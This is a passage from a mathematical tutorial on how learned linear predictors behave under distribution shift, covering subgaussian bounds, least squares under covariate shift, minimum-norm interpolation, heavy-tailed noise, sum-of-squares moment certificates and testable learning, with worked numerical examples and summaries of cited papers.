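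For normal inputs with variance σ² in every direction, the Wasserstein bound is never worse than the KL bound. This is because Talagrand proved a result that implies W₁(P,Q) ≤ σ√(2 KL(Q‖P)) for every Q, whatever the number of features. Bobkov and Götze proved that a distribution P satisfies this inequality for every Q exactly when every 1-Lipschitz function of the inputs has variance proxy σ² under P.

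However, the Wasserstein distance protects rare events even less than the KL divergence does. Moving every input by a tiny amount can flip the labels of all those that lie just beside the decision boundary. For a score to reach t + r under Q, either its partner under P must already have reached t, or the pair must differ by at least r. By Markov's inequality,

Q(⟨w,x⟩ ≥ t + r) ≤ P(⟨w,x⟩ ≥ t) + ‖w‖ · W₁(P,Q)/r.

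If ‖w‖ · W₁(P,Q) = 0.01 and scores above t occur once in a million inputs under P, scores above t + 1 may occur once in a hundred under Q. The second term shrinks only in proportion to 1/r, so the exponentially small failure probabilities that hold under P are not guaranteed under Q.

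## What changes when the weights are learned from data?

The bounds so far treat the weights as fixed, but training computes them from random data. If the shift is independent of those data, this makes no difference. Let D be the training data and ŵ the weights that training produces from D. Now condition on D, which means considering only the cases in which the data take one particular value. In those cases ŵ is a fixed vector, and because of the independence δ has the same distribution as before. The Chernoff bound for fixed weights therefore applies:

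P(⟨ŵ,δ−ν⟩ ≥ σ‖ŵ‖√(2 ln(1/η)) | D) ≤ η.

This is true for every possible D, so the overall probability is also at most η. The argument holds for any training procedure that makes no use of the shift, even one that fits every label exactly or discards a hundred earlier models.

Conditioning doesn't make the training inputs representative, though. If a regression reproduces every ±1 label, each training input has a margin of exactly 1, and the stability theorem correctly implies that a mild independent shift rarely flips those labels. But margins on fresh inputs can be much smaller, so we need held-out data to estimate their distribution.

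### The price of choosing weights after the shift

Independence fails if someone uses shifted inputs to choose the weights. Suppose the packing house trains 1,000 graders, tries them all under the new lamp and keeps the one that seems to work best. Its weights depend on δ, so conditioning on the training data no longer makes them a fixed vector independent of the shift.

The remedy is to bound all the candidates at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if N candidates of unit length are fixed before the shift, the probability that any of their fluctuations reaches t is at most N exp(−t²/(2σ²)). Setting this equal to η gives an allowance of σ√(2 ln(N/η)), which applies to whichever candidate is selected.

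| Unit-length weights chosen from | Allowance for η = 1% |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 candidates | 4.80σ |
| 1,000,000 candidates | 6.07σ |
| All unit vectors with 10,000 features | 102σ |

A million candidates only double the allowance. Some increase is unavoidable because the largest of 1,000 independent standard normal variables averages about 3.2.

The last row is much larger because unrestricted weights can align with the fluctuation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨w,δ−ν⟩ is at most ‖δ−ν‖ for a unit vector w, with equality when w points along δ−ν. If each of d features has variance σ², the average of ‖δ−ν‖² is dσ², so allowing any choice of weights increases the fluctuation term by a factor of about √d.

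There are infinitely many unit vectors, so we can't apply the union bound to them directly. A covering argument replaces them with a finite set:

1. Choose as many unit vectors as possible such that any two are more than 1/2 apart. Every unit vector is then within 1/2 of a chosen one, since otherwise we could add it to the set.
2. Balls of radius 1/4 around the chosen vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 5/4. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most 5ᵈ of them.
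3. Let z = δ−ν, let w be the unit vector along z, and let v be the nearest chosen vector. Then ‖z‖ = ⟨v,z⟩ + ⟨w−v,z⟩ ≤ ⟨v,z⟩ + ‖z‖/2, so ‖z‖ ≤ 2⟨v,z⟩.
4. The union bound with N = 5ᵈ gives ‖z‖ ≤ 2σ√(2(d ln 5 + ln(1/η))) with probability at least 1 − η.

The growth with √d is right, but the constant is poor. For 10,000 features, the result is 359σ. A sharper bound follows from averaging over an auxiliary normal vector, as in the derivation of the squared-error bound for a changed input distribution:

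‖δ−ν‖² ≤ σ²(d + 2√(d ln(1/η)) + 2 ln(1/η)),

which gives the 102σ in the table.

Many procedures restrict how the weights can change. If adaptation can only move the weights within a k-dimensional subspace chosen in advance, k replaces d in the bound on the adapted part. If adaptation starts from fixed weights w₀ and moves them by at most ρ in Euclidean distance, it adds at most ρ‖δ−ν‖ to the fluctuation. With 10,000 features, ‖w₀‖ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, this adds about 1σ to the allowance.

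These allowances also assume the most harmful choice of weights, although adaptation is meant to help. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies a linear classifier that learns from its own predictions on unlabelled target inputs. The spurious features predict the label in the source, but in the target they are normally distributed noise independent of the label. Training repeatedly lowers the average of exp(−|⟨w,x⟩|), which favours scores far from zero, while keeping w at unit length.

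Whether this removes the spurious weights depends on the starting classifier. If the signal features alone give a score of 3, adding standard normal noise raises the average loss from 0.050 to 0.081, so training shrinks the spurious weights. If the signal score is 0, the same noise lowers the loss from 1 to 0.52, so training makes those weights grow. Chen and colleagues proved that the spurious weights shrink to any chosen size ε after a number of steps of order log(1/ε). Their proof assumes that the signal features form well-separated clusters of a regular shape, and that the source classifier is already fairly accurate on the target and relies little on the spurious features. They also constructed a case in which most inputs have confident, correct predictions, but a minority near the boundary makes the spurious weights grow even though the initial loss is small.

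### Least squares under covariate shift

Even when the shift is independent of the training data, it can increase the loss caused by errors in the learned weights. For least squares, we can calculate this increase.

Let the n training inputs be the rows of a matrix X, and suppose each label is yᵢ = ⟨w*,xᵢ⟩ + ξᵢ. Here w* is the true weight vector, which is the same in the source and the target, and ξ is label noise. The entries of ξ are independent, with mean zero and variance proxy σ², which from here on refers to the labels rather than to an additive shift. If XᵀX is invertible, least squares gives ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The error at a target point x follows in three steps:

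1. Substituting y = Xw* + ξ gives ŵ − w* = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀξ.
2. The error of the prediction is therefore ⟨ŵ−w*,x⟩ = ⟨a,ξ⟩, where a = X(XᵀX)⁻¹x. This is a weighted sum of the label noise.
3. If we treat X and x as fixed, so is a. By the sum rule, the error has variance proxy σ²‖a‖² = σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

With probability at least 1 − η, the absolute error at x is at most σ√(2 ln(2/η) · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x). This is a fixed-design analysis, which treats the inputs as given and only the labels as random. The bound holds whichever distribution x comes from, as long as the choice of x doesn't depend on the label noise. The shift affects the bound only through xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, which is large when x points in a direction in which the training inputs vary little.

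The number of features doesn't appear explicitly in this bound because x is a single direction. *Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) uses the same reasoning to estimate the average label in the target. The paper is mainly about off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a decision rule would perform from data collected under another rule. Linear regression under covariate shift is the simplest case. If x̄ is the mean of the target inputs, the estimate ⟨ŵ,x̄⟩ is a weighted average of the training labels. The weights depend on X but not on the labels, and they make the weighted average of the training inputs equal x̄. Conditioning on the inputs therefore leaves a sum of independent noise terms with fixed weights, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

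A bound that must hold for every x at once includes the factor of √d. Among all x with xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x ≤ 1, the largest error is the length of the projection of ξ onto the d-dimensional space spanned by the columns of X. If each noise term has variance σ², the average squared length of this projection is dσ². With 50 features and a failure probability of 1%, the allowance for one such x is at most 3.3σ, while the allowance for all of them is 9.5σ. A buyer who uses a price model to find the most underpriced house needs the larger allowance, because the search tends to pick out houses with large model errors. Li and Jiang point out that bounds for online reinforcement learning commonly include the √d for this reason, whereas estimating one average in the target does not require it.

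### Which directions dominate the average error

To find the average squared error over the target, suppose each noise term has variance σ². The error ŵ − w* then has covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Writing Σ_Q for the average of xxᵀ under Q, and averaging xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x over the target, gives

average squared error = σ² tr(Σ_Q(XᵀX)⁻¹),

where tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. This excludes the noise in the target labels themselves, which no predictor can remove. If the source and target inputs vary along the same perpendicular directions, with variance sᵢ in the source and tᵢ in the target, XᵀX is approximately n times the source covariance and the error is about (σ²/n)(t₁/s₁ + … + t_d/s_d). Without a shift this is σ²d/n.

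Suppose two features have mean zero. In the source they are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 0.01, and in the target both have variance 1. With n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, XᵀX is close to diag(1000, 10), so its inverse is close to diag(0.001, 0.1).

| Distribution | Error from feature 1 | Error from feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 × 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Target | 1 × 0.001 | 1 × 0.1 | 0.101 |

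The target error is about 50 times the source error, although the relation between input and label hasn't changed. A test on fresh source data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the second feature varies too little there for its poorly estimated weight to matter. If the inputs are normal, the KL bound on squared error gives a valid but looser limit of 0.22.

Another 100 source examples would lower the target error only from 0.101 to 0.092. Adding 100 labelled target examples instead would make XᵀX about diag(1100, 110) and lower the error to 0.010, because target inputs have a hundred times as much variance as source inputs in the direction that the source covers poorly.

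### What a random design adds

Above, we replaced XᵀX with n times the true source covariance Σ_P. But X is random, so we must also check that the sample covariance XᵀX/n is close to Σ_P. We measure the error relative to the true variance in each direction, because an error of 0.01 is negligible for a feature with variance 1 but could make a feature with variance 0.01 seem constant. So we rescale the inputs to z = Σ_P^(−1/2)x, which has variance 1 in every direction, and require the sample variance of z to lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε in all directions at once.

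Assume that z is a subgaussian vector with variance proxy K². For one fixed unit vector u, the sample variance is the average of the n terms ⟨u,zᵢ⟩². These are subexponential rather than subgaussian, but for small ε their average still concentrates, and the probability of a deviation greater than ε is at most 2 exp(−cnε²/K⁴) for some constant c. A covering argument extends this to all directions. This time a set of at most 9ᵈ unit vectors, with every unit vector within 1/4 of one of them, limits the largest deviation to twice the largest one in the set. The union bound multiplies the failure probability by 9ᵈ, so it's enough to have

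n ≥ C K⁴(d + ln(1/η))/ε²

for some constant C. Then (XᵀX)⁻¹ is at most Σ_P⁻¹/((1−ε)n) in every direction, and the target error is at most σ² tr(Σ_QΣ_P⁻¹)/((1−ε)n). One check on the source inputs thus covers every target distribution.

For normal inputs with mean zero, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is exactly Σ_P⁻¹/(n−d−1) when n > d + 1. In the example with two features, using this exact average instead of the simple formula raises the target error only from 0.1010 to 0.1013. With 500 features and 1,000 examples, it roughly doubles the error, and the error grows without limit as n approaches d + 1.

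The size of K matters as much as the number of features. A feature that is nonzero in only one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being zero throughout a sample of 1,000 inputs. If it is, XᵀX isn't invertible and the data contain no information about the feature's weight. The condition on n excludes this case because the feature has a very large variance proxy after rescaling. When XᵀX isn't invertible, Li and Jiang use a pseudo-inverse. If the target mean has a component outside the span of the training inputs, this leaves a bias that concentration in the label noise doesn't reduce.

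### Can another estimator do better?

Least squares does not use unlabelled target inputs, even when we have them. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, asked how much these inputs could help. They considered estimators that are linear in the training labels, and looked for the one with the smallest average target error for the worst possible w* of length at most r. Such an estimator is called minimax linear.

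If the source and target share their directions of variation, the minimax linear estimator multiplies the least-squares weight in direction i by 1 − λ/√tᵢ, or by zero if that is negative, where r, the noise and the covariances determine λ. The weights that matter least in the target therefore shrink most. Ridge regression, the usual alternative, adds a penalty on ‖w‖² to least squares and multiplies the weight in direction i by sᵢ/(sᵢ+λ). The weights that the source determines poorly then shrink most, however much they matter in the target. Without shared directions, the minimax linear estimator has no closed form, but convex optimisation can find it efficiently.

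For normal label noise, Lei and colleagues proved that the minimax linear estimator's worst-case error is within a factor of 1.25 of the best any estimator can achieve, if the source and target covariances share eigenvectors or the target inputs vary along only one direction. In the example with two features and r = 1, the estimator shrinks both weights by 9% and lowers the worst-case error from 0.101 to 0.092. Ridge regression with λ = 0.001 also achieves 0.092. The theorem implies that no estimator can get below 0.073, so most of the error comes from information missing from the source data.

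In other cases the choice of estimator matters more. Lei and colleagues constructed an example in which ridge regression, even with the best λ, is worse than their estimator by a factor of about d^(1/4). But they also showed that if w* is random and normal, with equal variance in every direction, ridge regression has the smallest average error for every target distribution. The reason to use their estimator is therefore to protect against the worst w*. It also did better than ridge regression for randomly chosen w* in simulations with 50 features, 2,000 labelled source examples and 2,000 unlabelled target inputs, and its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the covariances. Estimating Σ_Q from unlabelled inputs adds little error once their number is well above d + ln(1/η), by the same covariance argument as for the source.

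Later work examined what is possible without these restrictions. According to *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that maximum likelihood on source data alone achieves the best possible worst-case rate whenever the model is correct. For linear regression with normal noise, maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares, and the rate is tr(Σ_QΣ_P⁻¹)/n.

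If no linear function describes the labels exactly, the best linear predictor for the source generally differs from the best one for the target. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each source example's loss by the density ratio dQ/dP, but it requires an accurate estimate of that ratio. A newer "doubly robust" method adds a preliminary regression fit, whose predictions on unlabelled target inputs offset part of the error in the ratio. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) proves finite-sample bounds for this method. One term in the bounds is four times the product of the errors in the estimated ratio and the preliminary regression, so if both errors are 0.1, the term is 0.04. Other terms depend on the sample sizes and the complexity of the class of predictors. For parametric models, such as linear regression, the paper obtains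 an error of order 1/n.

Their theorem for general predictors assumes bounded labels, bounded preliminary estimates and a class of predictors that contains the true relation. It therefore doesn't cover a linear predictor fitted to a nonlinear relation, the case where ordinary least squares most needs correcting.

### When there are more features than examples

If d exceeds n, XᵀX is never invertible and infinitely many weight vectors can fit the training labels exactly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. It also fits the label noise, yet its error on fresh source data can tend to zero as n grows, which is called benign overfitting.

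This can happen when the source inputs have k major directions with large variance and R minor directions, each with small variance s, where R is very large. As in the earlier calculation with nuisance features, the interpolator fits the noise ξᵢ in the i-th label by adding a small multiple of the i-th input's minor part to the weights. The minor part has squared length about Rs, so the multiple is about ξᵢ/(Rs). The additions for different examples are almost orthogonal, so over n examples their squared lengths add up to about nσ²/(Rs). The resulting change in the prediction on a fresh source input has variance s · nσ²/(Rs) = σ²n/R.

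Estimating the k major weights contributes a further σ²k/n, as in least squares. If the target multiplies the variance of the major directions by a and that of the minor ones by b, the two contributions become

σ²(a·k/n + b·n/R).

In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) proved upper and lower bounds of this form, up to constant factors, that also hold when the minor directions have unequal variances. R is then the square of the sum of the minor variances, divided by the sum of their squares. They assume that the source and target covariances share the same principal directions and that the rescaled source inputs have independent subgaussian coordinates. The formula covers only the error from label noise, which dominated in their simulations.

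The table applies it to n = 1,000, k = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Minor directions R | Source | Target with a = 2, b = 0.1 | Target with a = 0.5, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.205 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.007 |

The same shift can help or harm, depending on R. With 10,000 minor directions, most of the error comes from fitted noise, so the change in the minor directions determines whether the error rises or falls. With a million, the fitted noise is spread so thinly that the change in the major directions determines this instead. Interpolation stays harmless on the target as long as a grows more slowly than n/k and b more slowly than R/n. Adding minor directions therefore protects only against shifts in those directions.

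Mallinar and colleagues also tested linear interpolators on CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to two classes. Blurring the test images, which lowers the variance of the inputs, raised accuracy above its level on the original images. Adding noise, which increases the variance in the minor directions, lowered accuracy. These results agree with the theory, even though its assumptions of shared directions and a linear relation don't hold exactly for these images. This suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on either assumption being exact.

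Tang and colleagues removed the assumption of shared directions and allowed any target distribution with a finite second moment. In their upper bound, the minor directions of the source must still be numerous, but those of the target only need to have a small overall variance. The error on the target is then of order 1/n under these conditions:

- The number of major directions stays fixed, and R grows at least as fast as n².
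- No major direction has much more variance in the target than in the source, and the overall variance in the minor directions doesn't grow much either.
- The true weights lie almost entirely in the major directions.
- The ridge penalty and the sum of the minor variances add up to at most the order of √n.

In simulations with 10 major and n² minor directions, the shifts raised the variance in a major direction by a factor of up to 100. On logarithmic scales, the error fell with sample size at a slope close to −1, as the theory predicts, but larger shifts gave larger errors at every sample size.

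### When the target varies in the minor directions

If the target has substantial variance in the minor directions, even a well-tuned ridge penalty can fail. Tang and colleagues proved this for a source with a few major directions of variance 1 and about √n minor ones of variance about 1/√n. The target has variance 1 in every direction, and the true weights use only the major ones. There are far fewer features than training examples, so the failure doesn't require interpolation.

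A rough calculation gives the target error in terms of λ, the penalty added to XᵀX. In each minor direction, XᵀX is about √n, so the fitted noise gives the weight a variance of σ²√n/(√n+λ)². Summing over √n such directions gives an error of σ²n/(√n+λ)² on the target. If λ is about √n, this error doesn't shrink as n grows. A larger λ reduces it to about σ²n/λ², but also shrinks the major weights, which adds an error of about ‖w*‖²λ²/n². The product of the two errors is always σ²‖w*‖²/n, so their sum is at least 2σ‖w*‖/√n. The sum is smallest when λ is of order n^(3/4).

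Principal component regression avoids this compromise. It estimates the k directions with the largest variance from half of the training inputs, then fits least squares in those directions with the other half and sets all other weights to zero. If the true weights lie in the major directions and the sample separates these clearly from the rest, the error is of order 1/n. In simulations, its error fell with a slope of −0.99 on logarithmic scales, compared with −0.48 for the best ridge penalty.

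The method assumes that the true weights are zero or nearly zero in the directions it discards. Source data contain little information about those directions, so the assumption is hardest to check in the directions that matter most for the target.

### Adding a few labelled target examples

A small labelled sample from the target provides some of the missing information. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proposed a two-step method that first computes the minimum-norm interpolator of the source data, then finds the weights closest to it that reproduce every target label. Within the span of the target inputs, the result equals the interpolator of the target data. It uses the source weights only in the remaining directions, about which the target data contain no information.

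Unlike the results above, their analysis allows the true weights to differ between source and target. It gives an exact answer when all inputs are independent standard normal variables. Let n_P be the number of source examples, σ² the variance of the source noise, w* the true weights in the target, and q the squared length of the difference between the two true weight vectors, divided by ‖w*‖². Using the source lowers the expected error exactly when q < 1 and

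(1 − q)‖w*‖²/σ² > d/(d − n_P − 1).

The right-hand side grows with n_P because a minimum-norm interpolator becomes very sensitive to label noise as the number of examples approaches the number of features. More source data can therefore increase the error. For d = 500, ‖w*‖² = 10, σ² = 1 and q = 0.4, the error is smallest with about 295 source examples, and with 416 or more the predictor is worse than one trained on the target data alone. With 50 target examples at the same noise level, using the best number of source examples lowers the error from 9.1 to 7.2. The gain is modest, since predicting zero for every input would give an error of 10.

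Covariate shift can reduce the extra error from source label noise. If the source covariance is c > 1 times the target covariance, this error is c times smaller, while the bias stays the same. Kim and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" covariate shift. As with the ratio tᵢ/sᵢ in least squares, the error falls because source inputs that vary more determine the weights more precisely.

Kim and colleagues also simulated three sources of 75 examples each and a target sample of 25, with up to 1,000 features. When only the true weights differed, the two-step method did better with each source than training on the target data alone, even with q = 0.6. Interpolating all the data together did much worse, because it forces one set of weights to fit conflicting relations. When the sources also varied along different directions from the target, one of the three made the two-step method worse than training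 on the target data alone. Cross-validation, which tests each predictor on target examples left out of its training, detected the harmful source in these simulations, but Kim and colleagues have not proved that it does so reliably.

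## Which assumptions fail in practice, and can they be tested?

Three common conditions can make the variance proxy of a score's fluctuation far larger than σ²‖w‖²: correlated features, data from several domains, and heavy-tailed disturbances. A bound that ignores them can be false, but we can correct for each one using something we can measure or enforce.

### Features that move together

If every feature shifts by the same amount, as under the flickering lamp, the proxy can rise from σ²‖w‖² to σ²‖w‖₁², which is up to d times as large. Much weaker dependence can also do damage. Suppose one shared normal factor accounts for a proportion ρ of the variance of each feature's shift, and independent normal noise accounts for the rest. The proxy of the score is then

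σ²(ρ(w₁ + … + w_d)² + (1 − ρ)‖w‖²).

For 10,000 weights of 0.01, ‖w‖ is 1 and the weights sum to 100. With ρ = 0.01 the variance proxy is 101σ², so the score fluctuates about ten times as much as it would under independence. If half the weights were −0.01 instead, the shared factor would cancel out of the score.

Detecting a correlation of 0.01 between two given features takes about 40,000 shifted inputs, but a hundredfold increase in the variance of the score is obvious after about ten. Measuring the variance of the score directly is therefore better than looking for correlations between features.

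The repair is to replace σ²‖w‖² with a multiple of the score's variance, wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the shift. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, study distributions that allow this because their moments in each direction scale with the standard deviation in that direction. Normal shifts allow it with a multiple of 1, whatever their covariance. For dust that settles on a feature with probability 0.01, the multiple is 10.8, and it grows without limit as the dust becomes rarer. A measured variance is therefore enough for this bound only if we also know something about the tails.

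### Pooled domains

Suppose the shifts come equally often from two hospitals, and w has unit length. One hospital's equipment raises the score by b on average and the other's lowers it by b, with a fluctuation of proxy σ² around each average. The MGF of the pooled shift is the average of the two hospitals' MGFs, so it is at most

½(exp(λb) + exp(−λb)) · exp(λ²σ²/2) ≤ exp(λ²(σ² + b²)/2).

The pooled proxy is therefore σ² + b². If the variance within each hospital is σ², no smaller proxy is valid, because the pooled variance is also σ² + b².

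This bound is correct for the pooled data but can be wrong for a single hospital. Take σ = 1, b = 5, normal fluctuations and an input with label +1 and margin 4. The pooled bound on the flip probability is exp(−16/52), or 74%. At the hospital that lowers scores, the average margin is −1 and the predicted label flips 84% of the time. At the other hospital, it almost never flips. An average over all patients can miss this failure. If only 1% of patients came from hospitals that lower scores and the others had no displacement, the overall flip rate would be below 1%.

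Applying the stability theorem to each domain separately, with its own ν and σ, fixes this. By the union bound, covering 20 known domains at once with a total failure probability of 1% raises the allowance only from 3.03σ to 3.90σ. The pooled proxy is right if the domain is itself random, for example when we don't know which hospital an image will come from. Neither calculation covers a new hospital whose displacement is unlike those in the data.

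Domains that differ only in spread are less of a problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at zero, with variances of 0.5 and 1.5 in every direction. The pooled variance is 1, but the smallest variance proxy for the mixture is 1.5, so the pooled bound also holds for the noisier domain.

### Heavy tails

Many disturbances are subexponential rather than subgaussian, such as those with a Laplace distribution, whose density at unit scale is proportional to exp(−|x|). This distribution satisfies a Bernstein condition, which bounds the moment generating function only for λ in a bounded interval. Under the sub-gamma form of this condition, with variance factor v and scale c, a disturbance exceeds its mean by more than √(2v ln(1/η)) + c ln(1/η) with probability at most η.

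The table compares the allowances for a variable with variance 1. The Bernstein row uses v = 1 and c = 1/√2, which are valid for the Laplace distribution.

| Assumption | Allowance for η = 1% | Allowance for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Variance only (Chebyshev) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Bernstein condition | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Subgaussian with proxy 1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Exact value for Laplace | 2.8 | 9.3 |

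Wrongly treating Laplace noise as subgaussian does no harm at a failure probability of 1%, but at one in a million it understates the probability of failure by a factor of about 300.

Spreading the weights over many independent features removes most of the difference. The variance factors of independent terms add, but the scale of their sum is only the largest of their scales. With 10,000 Laplace features and weights of 0.01, the variance factor v is still 1 but the scale c falls to 0.007, and the allowance at a probability of one in a million drops from 15.0 to 5.35.

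Averages of convex losses also have a Bernstein version. For subgaussian fluctuations, one can replace the unknown noise with normal noise about 25% larger. Normal noise can't play this role under a Bernstein condition, because its tails are too light. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* uses Laplace noise instead and finds the smallest multiple that works:

- If the subgaussian inequality with proxy σ² holds for |λ| ≤ 1/α, the multiple of the standard Laplace variable is the larger of σ and α.
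- Under the two-sided sub-gamma condition with v = σ² and c = α, the multiple is strictly larger than both, but at most (α + √(α² + 4σ²))/2. For σ = α = 1 it is about 1.415.

If the subgaussian inequality holds only for |λ| ≤ 10 in the earlier hinge-loss example, where the fluctuation has σ‖w‖ = 0.1, the upper bound on the average loss is still 0.050 at an average margin of 1. At an average margin of 1.4, it rises from 0.000024 in the subgaussian case to 0.0009. For a loss that depends on many scores at once, the multiple needed for the comparison grows at least like d^(1/4) in d dimensions, so no comparison with a single normalised distribution works equally well in all dimensions.

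Power-law tails are worse, because averaging doesn't remove them. If 10,000 independent features each exceed x with probability x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, and each has a weight of 0.01, the standard deviation of the score is 0.87. The score exceeds its mean by 10 with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, because a single feature can reach 1,000 and so add 10 to the score. For a normal variable with the same standard deviation, the probability would be below 10⁻³⁰.

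We can fix this by clipping, which here means replacing every feature value above 100 with 100. The average score falls by only 0.005, and Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables then gives an allowance of 9.2 at a probability of one in a million. Without clipping, Chebyshev's inequality gives 866.

Heavy tails also make training more vulnerable to corrupted data. In *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time*, Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues (2020) let an adversary replace a fraction ε of the training examples. If the inputs are only assumed to satisfy a condition on their fourth moments, the error in the learned weights is of order σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise. If the inputs and noise are subgaussian, the error is of order σε ln(1/ε). Ignoring constants, these are 0.1σ and 0.046σ for ε = 1%. In the heavy-tailed case, they first discard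 inputs much longer than √d, which barely changes the covariance. They then reweight the examples to keep the second moment of the gradients small, because an outlier that noticeably moves the average gradient must increase the second moment far more.

### What a finite sample cannot show

All these repairs require some knowledge of the tails, which data alone can't provide. Suppose a variable equals +100 or −100 with probability 10⁻⁶ each, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.02, but the calculation used for other rare symmetric faults gives an optimal variance proxy of about 360. A sample of 10,000 draws has a 98% chance of containing only zeros.

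The sample is then all zeros, just like a sample from a variable that is always zero. Any test that passes an all-zero sample 99% of the time will therefore pass this variable at least 97% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing even one outer value requires about 1.5 million draws. No sample size, however, gives an upper limit on the proxy that holds for every distribution, because replacing 100 with 1,000 makes the proxy 100 times as large without making the outer values any easier to find.

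A sample can, however, be used to bound the probability of a large deviation. If none of 10,000 independent draws exceeds t, the probability of exceeding t is at most 0.0003 with 95% confidence. This bound is useful for accuracy, but not for the average squared error, which rare large values can dominate.

When a bound depends on a proxy, the proxy has to come from outside the sample, for example from the range of values a sensor can report.

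### Certifying moments in every direction

For a fixed predictor, we need to bound the moments only in the direction of its weight vector. If the weights may still change, we need bounds that hold in every direction, and these can be hard to compute even when we know the distribution. The largest variance in any direction is easy to compute because it is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. But if the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can in general approximate the largest fourth moment in any direction to within a constant factor.

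Sums of squares provide a way around this for some distributions. Let X be a vector of d independent fair ±1 coins. For every direction v,

3‖v‖⁴ − E[⟨v,X⟩⁴] = 2(v₁⁴ + … + v_d⁴).

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, which proves that the fourth moment is at most 3 in every unit direction. For the m-th moment, a computer can search for such an expression by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. The program's size is d to a power proportional to m.

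Not every true inequality between polynomials has a proof of this form, so it matters which distributions have certificates. *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) showed that linear transformations of independent subgaussian features have them, as do certain mixtures. Diakonikolas and colleagues then proved that every subgaussian vector has certificates for all its even moments, with bounds optimal up to a constant. Many specialists had expected the opposite. Under another conjecture, the small-set expansion hypothesis, for any fixed number of moments there are distributions that satisfy subgaussian bounds on that many moments but have no useful certificate for the fourth. This obstacle does not affect the theorem, because a subgaussian distribution satisfies bounds on moments of all orders.

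The proof shows that a certificate exists without constructing it:

1. If there were no certificate, duality would provide a "pseudoexpectation", a linear rule that assigns a number to each polynomial and never assigns a negative number to a square, and that violates the inequality.
2. Replace the distribution with a large sample. Hölder's inequality, which has a sum-of-squares proof of its own, turns the m-th moment into the m-th power of the largest of many linear functions of the sample.
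3. Talagrand's comparison theorem bounds this maximum by a multiple of its value for normal samples.
4. Normal distributions have certificates, so their value is small and no pseudoexpectation can violate the inequality.

Diakonikolas and colleagues left open the case of exponential tails. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (Storozhenko, 2026) answers it for log-concave distributions, whose densities have concave logarithms, such as the exponential and Laplace distributions. If such a distribution has variance 1 in every direction, it has a certificate that its m-th moment is at most (Cm)ᵐ for a universal constant C, the same rate of growth as for an exponential variable. Storozhenko also reports a 2026 theorem of Hopkins and Tiegel that needs only a bound on one even moment, but its certificate is weaker by a factor that depends on the number of features, d. For fourth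 moments and 10,000 features, the certified value is about 100 times the true bound, apart from constants.

In the earlier resilience argument, finding a good subset of a corrupted dataset could take exponential time. If we instead search for a subset whose m-th moments have one of these certificates, a semidefinite program can estimate the mean in polynomial time for any fixed m. The error is of order ε^(1−1/m) when a fraction ε of the data is bad. For ε = 1%, using fourth moments instead of second moments lowers the error from order 0.1 to order 0.03. However, the required sample size grows like a power of dᵐ, where d is the number of features, and dᵐ is 10⁸ for d = 100 and m = 4.

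A certificate computed from a sample does not account for values that the sample missed. For example, a sample of 10,000 zeros has a perfect certificate because all its moments are zero, even if the underlying distribution occasionally produces large values.

### Accepting or rejecting the target

The difficulty is greatest for the target, whose distribution we usually know least about. Some guarantees assume that it is well behaved. For example, *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) protects against the worst distribution near the source but assumes that this unseen distribution has concentrated tails.

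Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, replace the assumption with a test. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a classifier. In the simplest setting, one classifier of a known type labels both distributions correctly. The learner must then satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − η:

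- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the target.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Soundness must hold for every target distribution, but the source distribution must be of a known kind, such as standard normal. Checking whether the two distributions are equal generally takes a number of samples exponential in d, though the learner needs to check only the properties that affect its predictions.

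For a linear classifier without a threshold and standard normal source inputs, the test is roughly a margin check. The learner first estimates the true unit weight vector w by ŵ, to within a small distance β. The score of a target input x can be wrong by at most β‖x‖, so its label is certain whenever |⟨ŵ,x⟩| exceeds β‖x‖. The learner rejects if more than a fraction 3ε/4 of the target inputs have uncertain labels. With 100 features and ε = 5%, this takes about 89,000 labelled source examples and 2,400 target inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant.

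### The moment-matching test

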